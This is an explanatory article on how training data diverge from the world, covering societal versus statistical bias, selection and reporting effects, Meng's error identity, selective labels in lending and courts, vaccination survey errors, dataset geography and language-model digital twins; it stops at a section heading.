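# Bias and the gap between the world and its record in machine learning training data

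## How the world becomes a dataset

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The examples, called training data, may be loan histories, hospital bills, police reports, captioned photographs, or enormous amounts of text from the web. Engineers choose a model, which is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the model's outputs match the examples as closely as possible.

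Training data are always a record of the world that somebody made, usually for another purpose. The record can differ from the world systematically. For example, victims report some crimes less often than others, and a hospital's accounts show what a patient's care cost, which is easier to record than how ill the patient was. People often use "bias" to mean this mismatch between the world and its record, but they also often use it to mean injustice in the world that accurate data reproduce. The two problems have different remedies, and using one word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

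### Why a model copies its record

The mismatch passes into the model because the model is tuned to fit the training data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe the aim of ordinary supervised learning (learning from cases that come with the right answer attached) as finding a function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y). Here x is the information the model receives about a case, y is the recorded answer, and J is a penalty for getting it wrong. The average is taken over the training data, and the formula does not include the true distribution of cases.

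The simplest possible model outputs a single number for each place. If the penalty is the square of the error, the number with the lowest total penalty is the average of the recorded values for that place. If the recorded values are too low, the output that minimizes the penalty is too low as well. Larger models process their inputs in far more elaborate ways, but they are fitted to the same recorded values. Kristian Lum and William Isaac made this point about policing software in a 2016 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, writing that such algorithms are "designed to learn and reproduce patterns in the data they are given". They added that police records measure some mixture of crime, policing strategy and the relations between police and residents, rather than crime itself.

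Models do not always copy the unfair patterns in their data. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that models reproduce these patterns "to the extent that they are predictive", and a crude model may miss a pattern altogether. Such misses are accidental, though, and tend to become rarer as models improve.

### Two gaps, one word

The same paper contains the distinction on which most of what follows depends. Mitchell and colleagues relate three things: the world as it should be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Societal bias lies between the world as it should be and the world as it is. It consists of objectionable features of society, which the data then contain. Statistical bias lies between the world as it is and the world according to the data. They define it as a systematic mismatch between the training sample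 and the world as it currently is, and they trace it to unrepresentative sampling and to errors of measurement. (In statistics proper, bias is a property of an estimator, the rule for calculating a quantity from data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they are stretching the word. What they have in mind is the bias in whatever one would go on to estimate.)

To distinguish statistical bias from normative bias, they imagine that somebody could measure crime perfectly. The data would then be free of statistical bias but not normative bias, because crime rates depend on the state of society and on what the law defines as a crime.

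Statistical bias, a gap between the data and the world, can share a cause with injustice, a gap between the world and what it ought to be. If police arrest members of one racial group more readily for the same conduct, then arrests are a distorted measure of crime, which is a statistical bias, and the policing that causes the distortion is an injustice. Calling a bias statistical therefore does not imply that its cause is innocent. The distinction is useful in practice because better recording can close the first gap but not the second.

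Other authors divide the subject differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Friedman and Nissenbaum with an early scheme, from 1996, that classes bias in a computer system as preexisting (rooted in social institutions), technical, or emergent in use. Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm. Their "historical bias" exists even with perfect sampling and measurement, so it corresponds closely to societal bias. Their "representation bias" and "measurement bias" cover most of the statistical kind, and the remaining three concern how people build, test and use the model. Their revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), has seven sources. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, is a separate problem that can occur even when the training data were recorded correctly.

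People disagree about whether a model should match the world as it is or the world as it ought to be, and the answer may depend on the use. The data match neither, which is easy to overlook in that dispute. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that most statistical measures of a model's bias use the supposedly correct classifications as their baseline. If those classifications come from a faulty record, a model can do well on these measures and still be wrong about the world.

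### W, R and D

Some notation helps define a faulty record precisely. Let W be the world distribution, which is how often each kind of case occurs in the population of interest, recorded or not. Let R = 1 if a case enters the record and R = 0 if it does not. Let D be the recorded distribution, which is how often each kind of case occurs in the records a dataset comes from.

Getting from W to D takes two steps. The recording process first keeps only the cases with R = 1. Write z for a kind of case, for instance a theft in a particular district. Among the cases that survive, its frequency is

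W(z | R = 1) = W(z) × P(R = 1 | z) / P(R = 1)

where P(R = 1 | z) is the chance that a case of kind z enters the record and P(R = 1) is that chance averaged over all cases. The process then distorts values. A clerk enters the wrong category, or a cost stands in for an illness. If M(z′ | z) is the probability that a surviving case of kind z goes down as z′, then

D(z′) = the sum over all z of M(z′ | z) × W(z | R = 1).

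The keeping step changes the proportions of different kinds of case only when P(R = 1 | z) varies with z. If every kind of case has the same chance of entering the record, the fraction in the first formula equals 1 and the proportions stay the same. A record that misses nine cases in ten can therefore still have the right proportions, though its totals will be far too low.

A study's assumptions about R are therefore worth checking. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime records from Baltimore, treats the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that happened, and acknowledges among its limitations that this is untrue. It then applies the same reporting probability to every neighbourhood. Apart from chance variation, this leaves each neighbourhood's share of crime unchanged, so the simulation cannot show how uneven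 reporting affects the fairness of policing software.

W also depends on the target population. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had shared. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) treats this text as a representative sample for modeling the worldview of Reddit users, and criticizes only its use to represent the general population. The size of the mismatch therefore changes with the target population, even though the text stays the same.

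### Two districts

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, each with 10,000 residents and 1,000 thefts a year. Victims report 60% of thefts to the police in A and 30% in B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Thefts in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that victims report | 60% | 30% |
| Thefts in the record | 600 | 300 |
| Share of the city's thefts (W) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
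| Share of the recorded thefts (D) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the average chance of entering the record is 0.45, so the formula gives A a recorded share of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.45, or two thirds. A model trained on this record rates A as twice as dangerous as B. If the police divide 30 patrols in proportion to the forecast, A gets 20 and B gets 10, although the districts need the same number.

Engineers normally test a model on records they held back from training, or on next year's, and neither test would reveal the mistake. Next year's record will again contain about 600 thefts in A and 300 in B, so the model's forecasts will look accurate. A model that forecast the true figure of 1,000 for each district would miss the recorded counts by about 400 in A and 700 in B, and would score worse. Baumann (2025) similarly argues in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that if police catch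 reoffenders from some groups less often than those from others, predicting recorded reoffending more accurately does not solve the problem.

A reporting rate of 60% is too high for ordinary theft in the United States. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a random sample of American households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported to the police. Based on its results, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) puts the reported share at about 25% for "other theft", which excludes burglaries and stolen vehicles. Reporting does vary by place, however. For 2020 to 2023, *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025) gives rates of 20% for victims who live in urban areas, 28% for suburban areas and 31% for rural areas. The rural rate is about one and a half times the urban rate, and both are averages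 over very large areas.

Reporting rates differ even more between kinds of theft. Victims reported 75% of motor vehicle thefts in 2024. Tapp and Coen's rates imply that vehicle thefts made up about 7% of all vehicle and other thefts that households suffered, but about 19% of those reported to the police. A model of theft trained on police files would therefore learn from data in which the share of vehicle thefts is more than twice what households experienced.

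The best evidence for single districts comes from Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and has published results by district. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses its figures for the first half of 2014. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33%, a wider ratio than in the invented city. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime, and 13% of those victims reported it. In Usme, 9% had been victims, and 33% of them reported it. That comes to roughly 23 reporting victims per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 30 in Usme, so the record ranks Usme higher for crime even though its residents were half as likely to have been victims.

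Akpinar and colleagues then simulated six years of crime in the city at these rates and fitted a type of forecasting model that police software has used, in which each crime temporarily raises the expected rate nearby. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecast. When trained on all crimes, it gave every district about the right number of hot spots. When trained only on reported crimes, it gave Usaquén an average of 20% of its true number, and Kennedy, a district where 28% of victims report, 126%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% report, had to have on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

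These crimes are simulated, and real ones would be messier. But the simulation generates crime by almost the same process the model assumes, so little besides the reporting rates can explain the error.

### One record, many worlds

Different worlds W can produce the same dataset D, so nobody can recover the true number of thefts in the invented city from its record alone. The recorded counts of 600 in district A and 300 in district B are consistent with 1,000 thefts in each district, with 60% reported in A and 30% in B. They are equally consistent with 600 thefts in A and 300 in B, with every theft reported.

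The ambiguity also affects trends. Lohr (2025) explains in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that police figures can fall because crime fell or because reporting did. Between 2023 and 2024, the FBI's violent crime rate fell by about 5%, while the household survey's estimate of violent crimes reported to police rose by a small amount that could be due to chance. Lohr thinks slightly different definitions may explain part of the difference.

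Even in simulations, different kinds of bias can be impossible to tell apart from the data alone. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) generates artificial data with separate parameters for historical bias and measurement bias, so the researcher knows which bias she introduced, and setting them all to zero gives unbiased data. But *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that in a commonly used model of this kind, historical bias and measurement bias in the label (the answer the model learns to predict) are mathematically equivalent. Poorer-quality labels for one group and past discrimination against that group produce the same numbers. Determining whether a disparity is statistical or societal therefore takes outside knowledge of how the data came about. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for districts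 whose crime records seem out of line with those of similar districts, but cautions that finding such a divergence is not the same as estimating the missing crime.

### What more data can fix

Every finite sample also contains chance error. In one year the reports from district A might number 585 or 615 instead of 600 because of how individual victims happened to decide whether to report. Chance error has no consistent direction and, unlike systematic mismatch, it shrinks as data accumulate.

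The two can be written side by side. Suppose an analyst estimates A's share of the city's thefts from n recorded thefts, treating each as an independent draw. The true share is 1/2 and the estimate settles towards 2/3. Its expected squared error is

(2/3 − 1/2)² + (2/3 × 1/3) / n = 1/36 + 2/(9n).

The 1/36 is the systematic part of the error, and the rest is due to chance. The two parts are equal when n is 8, but with one year's 900 records the chance part is already less than 1% of the systematic part. A century of records would shrink the chance part by a further factor of a hundred without changing the 1/36, so the analyst would have a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

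Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers who try the same remedy on different problems. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often. She adds pictures of women until the data has as many women as men, and the detector improves. Changing the mix works because her labels were sound and the model had too few women to learn from. Her colleague has a model that learns from past human ratings to rate job candidates, and it marks women down. He also collects many more rated women, but nothing changes, because the new ratings come from the same sort of raters as the old ones.

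A shortage of data about a group can arise without selection bias. Suresh and Guttag describe a group that makes up 5% of the population and 5% of a perfectly drawn sample. A model trained on that sample will still tend to be less reliable for that group. If its members vary as much as everyone else does, an average for them has more than four times the chance error of an average for the other 95%. More data of the same kind helps in this case, though slowly.

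The American crime survey unintentionally demonstrated both errors in 2024, when it randomly gave half its sample of households the old questionnaire and half a new one. Halving the sample increased the chance error in the old questionnaire's estimates, which a bigger sample would have reduced. The other error came from the way the questions were asked. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 79.3 other thefts per 1,000 households in 2024 under the old questionnaire and 104.6 under the new one, the latter with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.0. The two groups of households were alike and the definition of other theft was the same, and a difference of 25 is far too large to be chance, so the change of questionnaire must have raised the estimate by about a third.

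*Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) criticizes criminologists for sometimes comparing crime rates between places as if sampling variation were the only source of uncertainty. The margins of error that accompany most published statistics make this mistake easy, because they usually cover only sampling variation.

### The stages of recording

The single symbol R covers a sequence of events, and a case can drop out at several of them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes two for crime. A person has to report it, and the police then have to enter it in their database. In the paper's Kensington example, middle-class complainants tended to report crimes and the police tended to accept their reports. The police often rejected complaints from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities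 were less willing to complain at all, so the database has few records from either group. The paper still uses one overall reporting rate, because police forces almost never release the information needed to separate the two steps.

Across datasets in general, four stages are worth separating, in this order.

1. Selection settles which people, places and events are within reach of the record. The American survey interviews households, so a theft from a shop has no route into it.
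2. Reporting settles which of the events within reach somebody mentions or writes down. The 60% and 30% of the two districts belong here.
3. Measurement settles what values go down for a case: the category a clerk picks, the label an annotator attaches, the cost that stands in for an illness.
4. Filtering settles which finished records survive until training, after people or programs have thrown out those they judge incomplete, duplicate or unsuitable.

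Measurement acts through M, the distortion of values. Selection, reporting and filtering act through R, and their probabilities multiply, so moderate unevenness at several stages can produce large unevenness overall. Suppose an analyst cleans the theft data by deleting every report without an exact address, which keeps 90% of the reports from A and 60% of those from B. The cleaned file holds 540 thefts for A and 180 for B. A looks three times as dangerous as B, and nobody who receives only this file can tell how much of that difference came from the victims' reporting and how much from the analyst's deletions.

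## Who and what gets recorded

Selection starts before anyone answers a question. An analyst wants to know about a population but computes an average from only the part that some mechanism makes available. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a survey of illegal drug use among teenagers that includes only high school students, and so excludes dropouts and home-schooled teenagers. If dropouts use more drugs than students do, leaving them out lowers the survey's average, however many students take part.

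A survey's designer can improve the list it samples from, but according to Shahbazi and colleagues, people who build models usually have no control over data collection and work with "found data", which is most likely a biased sample. The harm this bias does depends on how strongly a case's chance of being in the data correlates with the quantity the analyst is studying, and an exact formula describes this relationship.

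### Meng's identity

Number the members of a population from 1 to N. Let x be the value of interest for each member, and let R, as before, be 1 for members who enter the record and 0 for the rest. Write f for the share of the population that the record contains. The average over the recorded members is the sum of R × x divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N turns this into avg(Rx) / f, where "avg" means the average over the whole population. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

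error = avg(Rx) / f − avg(x) = [avg(Rx) − f × avg(x)] / f.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and x, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance always equals the correlation of the two quantities, a number ρ between −1 and 1, multiplied by both of their standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) Call the standard deviation of x σ. For R, which is 1 for a share f of the members and 0 for the rest, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Putting these in produces the identity at the centre of Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018):

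error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the value being measured. The middle term shrinks as the record covers more of the population, and reaches zero when it covers all of it. The last term reflects how much the members differ, since if they were all alike, any one of them could represent the rest. The identity is purely algebraic, so it holds for every record, whether or not chance played a part in making it.

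The 2,000 thefts in the invented city can be used to check the formula. If x is 1 for a theft in district A and 0 for a theft in B, the true average is 1/2 and σ is 0.5. The police recorded 900 of the thefts, so f is 0.45, and the correlation between being recorded and happening in A is about 0.30. The error is then 0.30 × 1.11 × 0.5, or about one sixth, which matches the difference between the recorded share of two thirds and the true share of one half.

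Meng also converts the error into a sample size. If chance alone picks m members of a large population, the expected squared error of their average is about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

For the city, m is about 9, so an estimate of A's share from the 900 police reports is about as accurate as one from nine of the 2,000 thefts picked at random.

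### A poll of 2.3 million

Nobody can compute ρ from a record alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. After an election, however, the vote count supplies the true average. Meng took the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of American voters, and kept the 35,829 respondents whose turnout public files confirmed. He compared their answers with the actual result in each state and solved the identity for ρ, leaving the answers unweighted to measure the raw selection. The correlations centred around zero for Clinton's supporters but were almost all negative for Trump's, centring near −0.005. Trump's supporters were therefore slightly less likely to appear in the survey as Trump supporters.

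Meng imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he guessed might amount to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million answers. With f = 0.01, the middle term is 9.95, and σ is 0.5 for a nearly even race. Even a correlation as small as −0.005 then gives an error of −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, so the pool would put Trump's share about 2.5 points too low. Its effective sample size is about 400, for which the usual margin of error is 5 points, compared with roughly 0.06 points for 2.3 million answers.

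A small difference in response rates can produce such a correlation. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters answer the polls, ρ is about −0.005.

The figure of 400 is illustrative, because no such pool existed as a single dataset and Meng took the correlation from one survey. The state results are better evidence. For a given ρ, the identity implies that the error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population, so ordinary margins of error should fail worst in the biggest states. They did for Trump's vote. The 95% intervals contained his true share only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, and they missed by more as turnout rose. For Clinton's vote, the intervals contained 26 of 51 results, far below 95%, but the misses showed no clear trend with size.

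A large unplanned record can still be more accurate than a small random survey. The statistician Thomas Louis asked which to trust more, a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or an administrative file that covers 80% of the population. Meng answered that the file gives the smaller error as long as its ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit drops to about 13 times. Coverage helps much more as it approaches the whole population.

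### Three surveys of one vaccination campaign

The COVID-19 vaccination campaigns offered another chance to measure ρ, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The surveys asked American adults in early 2021 whether they had had a first dose. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group ran one with Facebook, the Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios ran the third with the pollster Ipsos.

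| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Source of respondents | Active Facebook users | Addresses with a known phone number or email | Panel recruited by post from an address list |
| Adults with no more than high school (39% in the population): before weighting | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| The same, after weighting | 21% | 39% | 39% |
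| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC's figure, and its 95% intervals contained that figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi-Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC's figure. In April, Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size below 10.

The CDC's count also has errors, because states sometimes report late. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations with the official figures 5% and 10% too high or too low. The official rate was about 60% in mid-May, so a 10% error in it would be 6 points, much less than the error in either large survey.

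All three surveys used weighting, which counts respondents from underrepresented groups more heavily. Delphi-Facebook weighted by age, gender and some other attributes, but not by education or race. As the table shows, people without a college education remained badly underrepresented, and they were less likely to be vaccinated, which accounts for part of the survey's error. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and it matched the population on education after weighting, but its estimate was still 14 points too high.

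Weighting by education uses the less-educated people who answered a survey to represent those who did not. This works only if both groups are equally likely to have had the vaccine. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the groups differed in their politics and in how rural an area they lived in. Neither large survey included a question about party affiliation, and neither weighted by any area smaller than a state, so their weights could not correct for these differences directly.

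Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one March wave of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high in the same period. Ipsos also gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. Only 21 people in that wave, about 2%, were in this group, but dropping them raised the estimate by half a point. Being small was not itself an advantage, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the benchmark.

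### India and Germany

Facebook's survey ran in many countries and did worse in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared it with the Indian government's vaccination registry from May to September 2021. The survey had 25,000 responses a week but overestimated first doses by 37 percentage points on average, and its median effective sample size was 2. Even after weighting, 66% of respondents were men and 74% had been to college, against 52% and 13% in the census. A telephone survey with about 2,700 responses a week used random sampling, but people could still choose not to answer. Its estimates were 14 points too high, with a median effective sample size of 9.

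The tendency for vaccinated people to enter the data, measured by ρ, was weaker in India than in the United States, at 0.0040 against 0.0079. But the Indian survey had fewer respondents from a much larger population, so the middle term of the identity was about 220 there and 33 in the United States. The error was therefore far larger in India.

Yang and colleagues also found that a biased survey can measure weekly change well. For the American Facebook data, the median effective sample size was 15 for estimating the vaccination rate itself and about 10,000 for estimating its change from one week to the next. A bias that barely moves in a week mostly cancels when one week's figure is subtracted from another's, but the small errors that remain can add up. The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, or about ten points over fourteen weeks, which is roughly how much the survey's error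 grew between February and May. The result is therefore consistent with Bradley and colleagues' warning that both large surveys overestimated the pace of vaccination over the whole period.

German surveys tended to underestimate vaccination rates at first and overestimate them later. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 50 surveys from 2021 and 2022 with the official figures. Among people aged 18 to 59, seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 were too low, and 23 of the 26 later ones were too high. Among people aged 60 and over, all ten early surveys were too low, and 29 of the 40 later ones were too high. Weighting reduced the error by only one or two points on average.

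She attributes the early surveys' results to selection. The first doses went to care home residents, people with serious illnesses and others whom general surveys have trouble reaching, so the surveys included too many people who were not yet eligible. Later, people who favored vaccination may have been more willing to take part. She thinks some unvaccinated respondents also claimed to have had the vaccine once getting it was expected, and an experiment in Germany supports this. The official figures may be somewhat low, which would make the later overestimates look larger than they were.

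So a survey's ρ can change over time. Bradley and colleagues note that this can happen even if every person's willingness to respond stays the same, because the set of vaccinated people changes. An analyst who had measured the German error in March and used it to correct the autumn estimates would probably have made them worse.

### What the identity leaves out

The identity assumes that recorded values are correct, so it does not separately account for people who claim a vaccination they never had. Their answers make the record wrong regardless of who is included in it. Bradley and colleagues computed ρ from each survey's total error, so their figure includes the effects of false answers and misunderstood questions as well as selection. The surveys also worded the question differently. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "I have" as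 one of the answers, while the other two asked directly. The effective sample sizes remain valid because they depend only on total error, but they do not prove that selection caused all of it.

The identity also concerns averages, which Yang and colleagues list among their study's limitations, and Meng leaves predictions about individuals to a sequel. A model that outputs one number per district is a set of averages, and the identity applies to each. For a model that uses many details of a case, the effect of selection depends on whether being recorded is related to the outcome among cases with the same inputs. If the two are unrelated, selection leaves the model with too few examples of some kinds of case, but what it learns from its examples is right on average. If they are related, the model will be wrong even about kinds of case that appear thousands of times in its training data.

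### Outcomes that exist only for some people

In lending and court records, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial date only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues for the term. The bank has a file on every applicant, but the files of rejected applicants don't show whether they would have repaid.

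Suppose 200 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer meets them all, lends to 100 and turns away 100 who seem evasive. Five of the borrowers default, and 25 of the people turned away would have defaulted. The recorded default rate is 5%, but the rate for all 200 would have been 15%. The files don't include the officer's impressions, so a model trained on them predicts 5% for every applicant with this file. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all such applicants, it will have three times as many defaults as it expected.

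As with the theft forecasts, testing against past records would not reveal the problem, because those records include only loans the officer approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the practice of training and testing only on people with known outcomes, which lenders call the "known good-bad" approach, and warns that it can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. One reason is that if the officer held one group to a stricter standard, the approved borrowers from that group would be unusually reliable, so comparing error rates between groups would mean comparing borrowers chosen by different standards.

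With no further information, anywhere from none to all of the 100 rejected applicants might have defaulted, so the overall default rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. If an analyst assumes that they would have defaulted between one and five times as often as the borrowers, the range narrows to between 5% and 15%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind for cases where decision makers may have acted on information missing from the file. Earlier methods that it cites assume that decision makers used only the information in the file.

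*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that when decisions determine which outcomes get recorded, the standard corrections for selection often fail, even if the data contain everything the decision maker saw. If judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, no outcomes are recorded for that kind, and giving more weight to the released defendants cannot supply them. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency as information about such cases.

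Child welfare and health care data, like data from courts and banks, lack outcomes for some people. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for cases that a screener passed on for investigation. In health care, a missing outcome can be mistaken for a good one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the real outcome, such as a patient's number of chronic illnesses, and Z is 1 if anybody observed it and 0 otherwise. Y is therefore 0 both for a patient with no illnesses and for a patient whose illnesses nobody observed, and an analyst who does not also have Z cannot tell them apart.

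### Places and people missing from images and text

Lenders know how many people applied, but nobody has a list of the population for collections of images and text from the web, so f and ρ are both unknown. Researchers can still count who and what the collections contain.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied which countries are represented in three large collections of captioned images that developers use to train image models. For 20 common things, such as houses and flags, they used a language model to work out which country each caption referred to. Among English captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%. Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. The number of images from a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy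 (0.82).

Part of this comes from the choice of language. In the Spanish captions of one collection, South America's share was 26.4%. Developers who train only on English captions therefore reduce South America's share themselves, in addition to whatever the web had already left out. The audit also counts only images whose captions name a place. If people mention the country more often in some places than in others, the shares are off by an unknown amount, though only a very large difference would produce a gap like Africa's.

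Pictures of houses or flags can also reasonably be judged against measures other than population. For some of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues could compare the images with estimates of how often the thing occurs in each country. By that measure, about a third of countries were underrepresented on average.

For text, the available figures are more indirect. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) traced who created the training datasets it examined. North American and European organizations had created the datasets containing 93% of the text, measured in tokens (the words and fragments of words that models process), 61% of the hours of speech and 60% of the hours of video. Organizations in Africa and South America had created little or nothing. These figures reflect where dataset creators are based, which can differ from where the content comes from, since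 a laboratory in Paris can compile texts from Senegal. On the content itself, *Alignment Debt* (2025) summarizes studies that mapped Wikipedia articles about places and found a large share in North America and Western Europe and few in much of Africa. It adds that developers of newer commercial language models have not published what they trained on, so outsiders cannot make such counts for the systems that most people use.

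By the reasoning above, a low share of data from Lagos would make a model wrong about houses there only if they differ from houses in Leeds in ways the model has to learn, and the model has too few examples to learn them from. To show that the make-up of a collection carries over to models, researchers have to compare the data with the models.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) compared gender bias in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, with gender bias in models trained on it. They could still retrieve about nine tenths of the images, and used software to find the people in them and label their apparent gender and race. They counted how often men and women appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories of people. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in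 two kinds of model: CLIP, which matches images to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

This is good evidence that models pick up the proportions in their data. It doesn't show how far those proportions differ from the world's, because the counts have no outside benchmark. The gender labels were reliable when people checked them, and the software never confused men with women in that check. The race labels are much less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human annotators scored about 0.65 with each other and 0.64 with the software.

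### Digital twins

Some companies now sell language models as substitutes for survey respondents. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a lot of information about one real person and then answers new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created twins of nearly 1,800 Americans by giving a model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Most of their results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Other models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

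Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, only slightly more than the same model given just 14 demographic facts (0.746) or no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at only about 0.20.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. An obvious explanation is that richer and better-educated people write more of the text that language models learn from, so the models imitate them better. Peng and colleagues call it "quite plausible" that the groups with more accurate twins are better represented in the training data, but they leave testing this to future research.

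Two of their other findings could explain the same pattern without any selection. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If the twins' answers bunch together, people whose own answers are near the bunch will score higher on the accuracy measure, which may be enough to explain why moderates score well. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to reason more carefully than the people they were imitating. Better-educated people probably get more factual questions right, so a model that answers them all correctly would resemble those people more closely even if its training text had represented everyone in proportion.

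Selection is therefore a reasonable guess about the twins, but there is much less evidence for it than in the vaccination surveys, where researchers had an official count to compare with. Researchers could first check whether the gap between richer and poorer people remains on questions that have no correct answer. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different shares from poorer and less-educated writers and see whether the gap changes.

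## What people write down and what they leave out

An event enters the record only if somebody mentions it, and people leave out most of what they see and do. A commuter who posts online every day will complain about the train that came late but not mention the many that came on time. Reporting bias is the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write or speak about them. It would exist even if everyone wrote an equal share of the text, because nearly everyone leaves out the punctual trains.

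### Why people skip the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow unspoken rules. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who says "I paid for the book" does not add "and then I owned it", because the listener can work that out.

Gordon and Van Durme applied this idea to machine learning in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They added that people also want to be interesting, and offered five hypotheses about what ends up in text:

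1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but not a man with two legs or a yellow pencil.
2. People report what they value even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed.
3. People leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual, such as a scratch on somebody's left bicep.
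4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and a celebrity magazine over-reports other things.
5. Some knowledge hardly ever appears in text, because people are born with it or learn it before they can speak. Examples are that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can walk through a wall.

If these hypotheses are right, rarity alone does not determine how much people write about something. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme examined, "brown hair" appeared only about one and a half times as often as "red hair". Far fewer people have red hair, so it was heavily overrepresented. The scratch on the bicep is also rare, but people don't mention it. An analyst therefore cannot recover the real-world distribution with a simple rule such as "the less people write about something, the more common it is".

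### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

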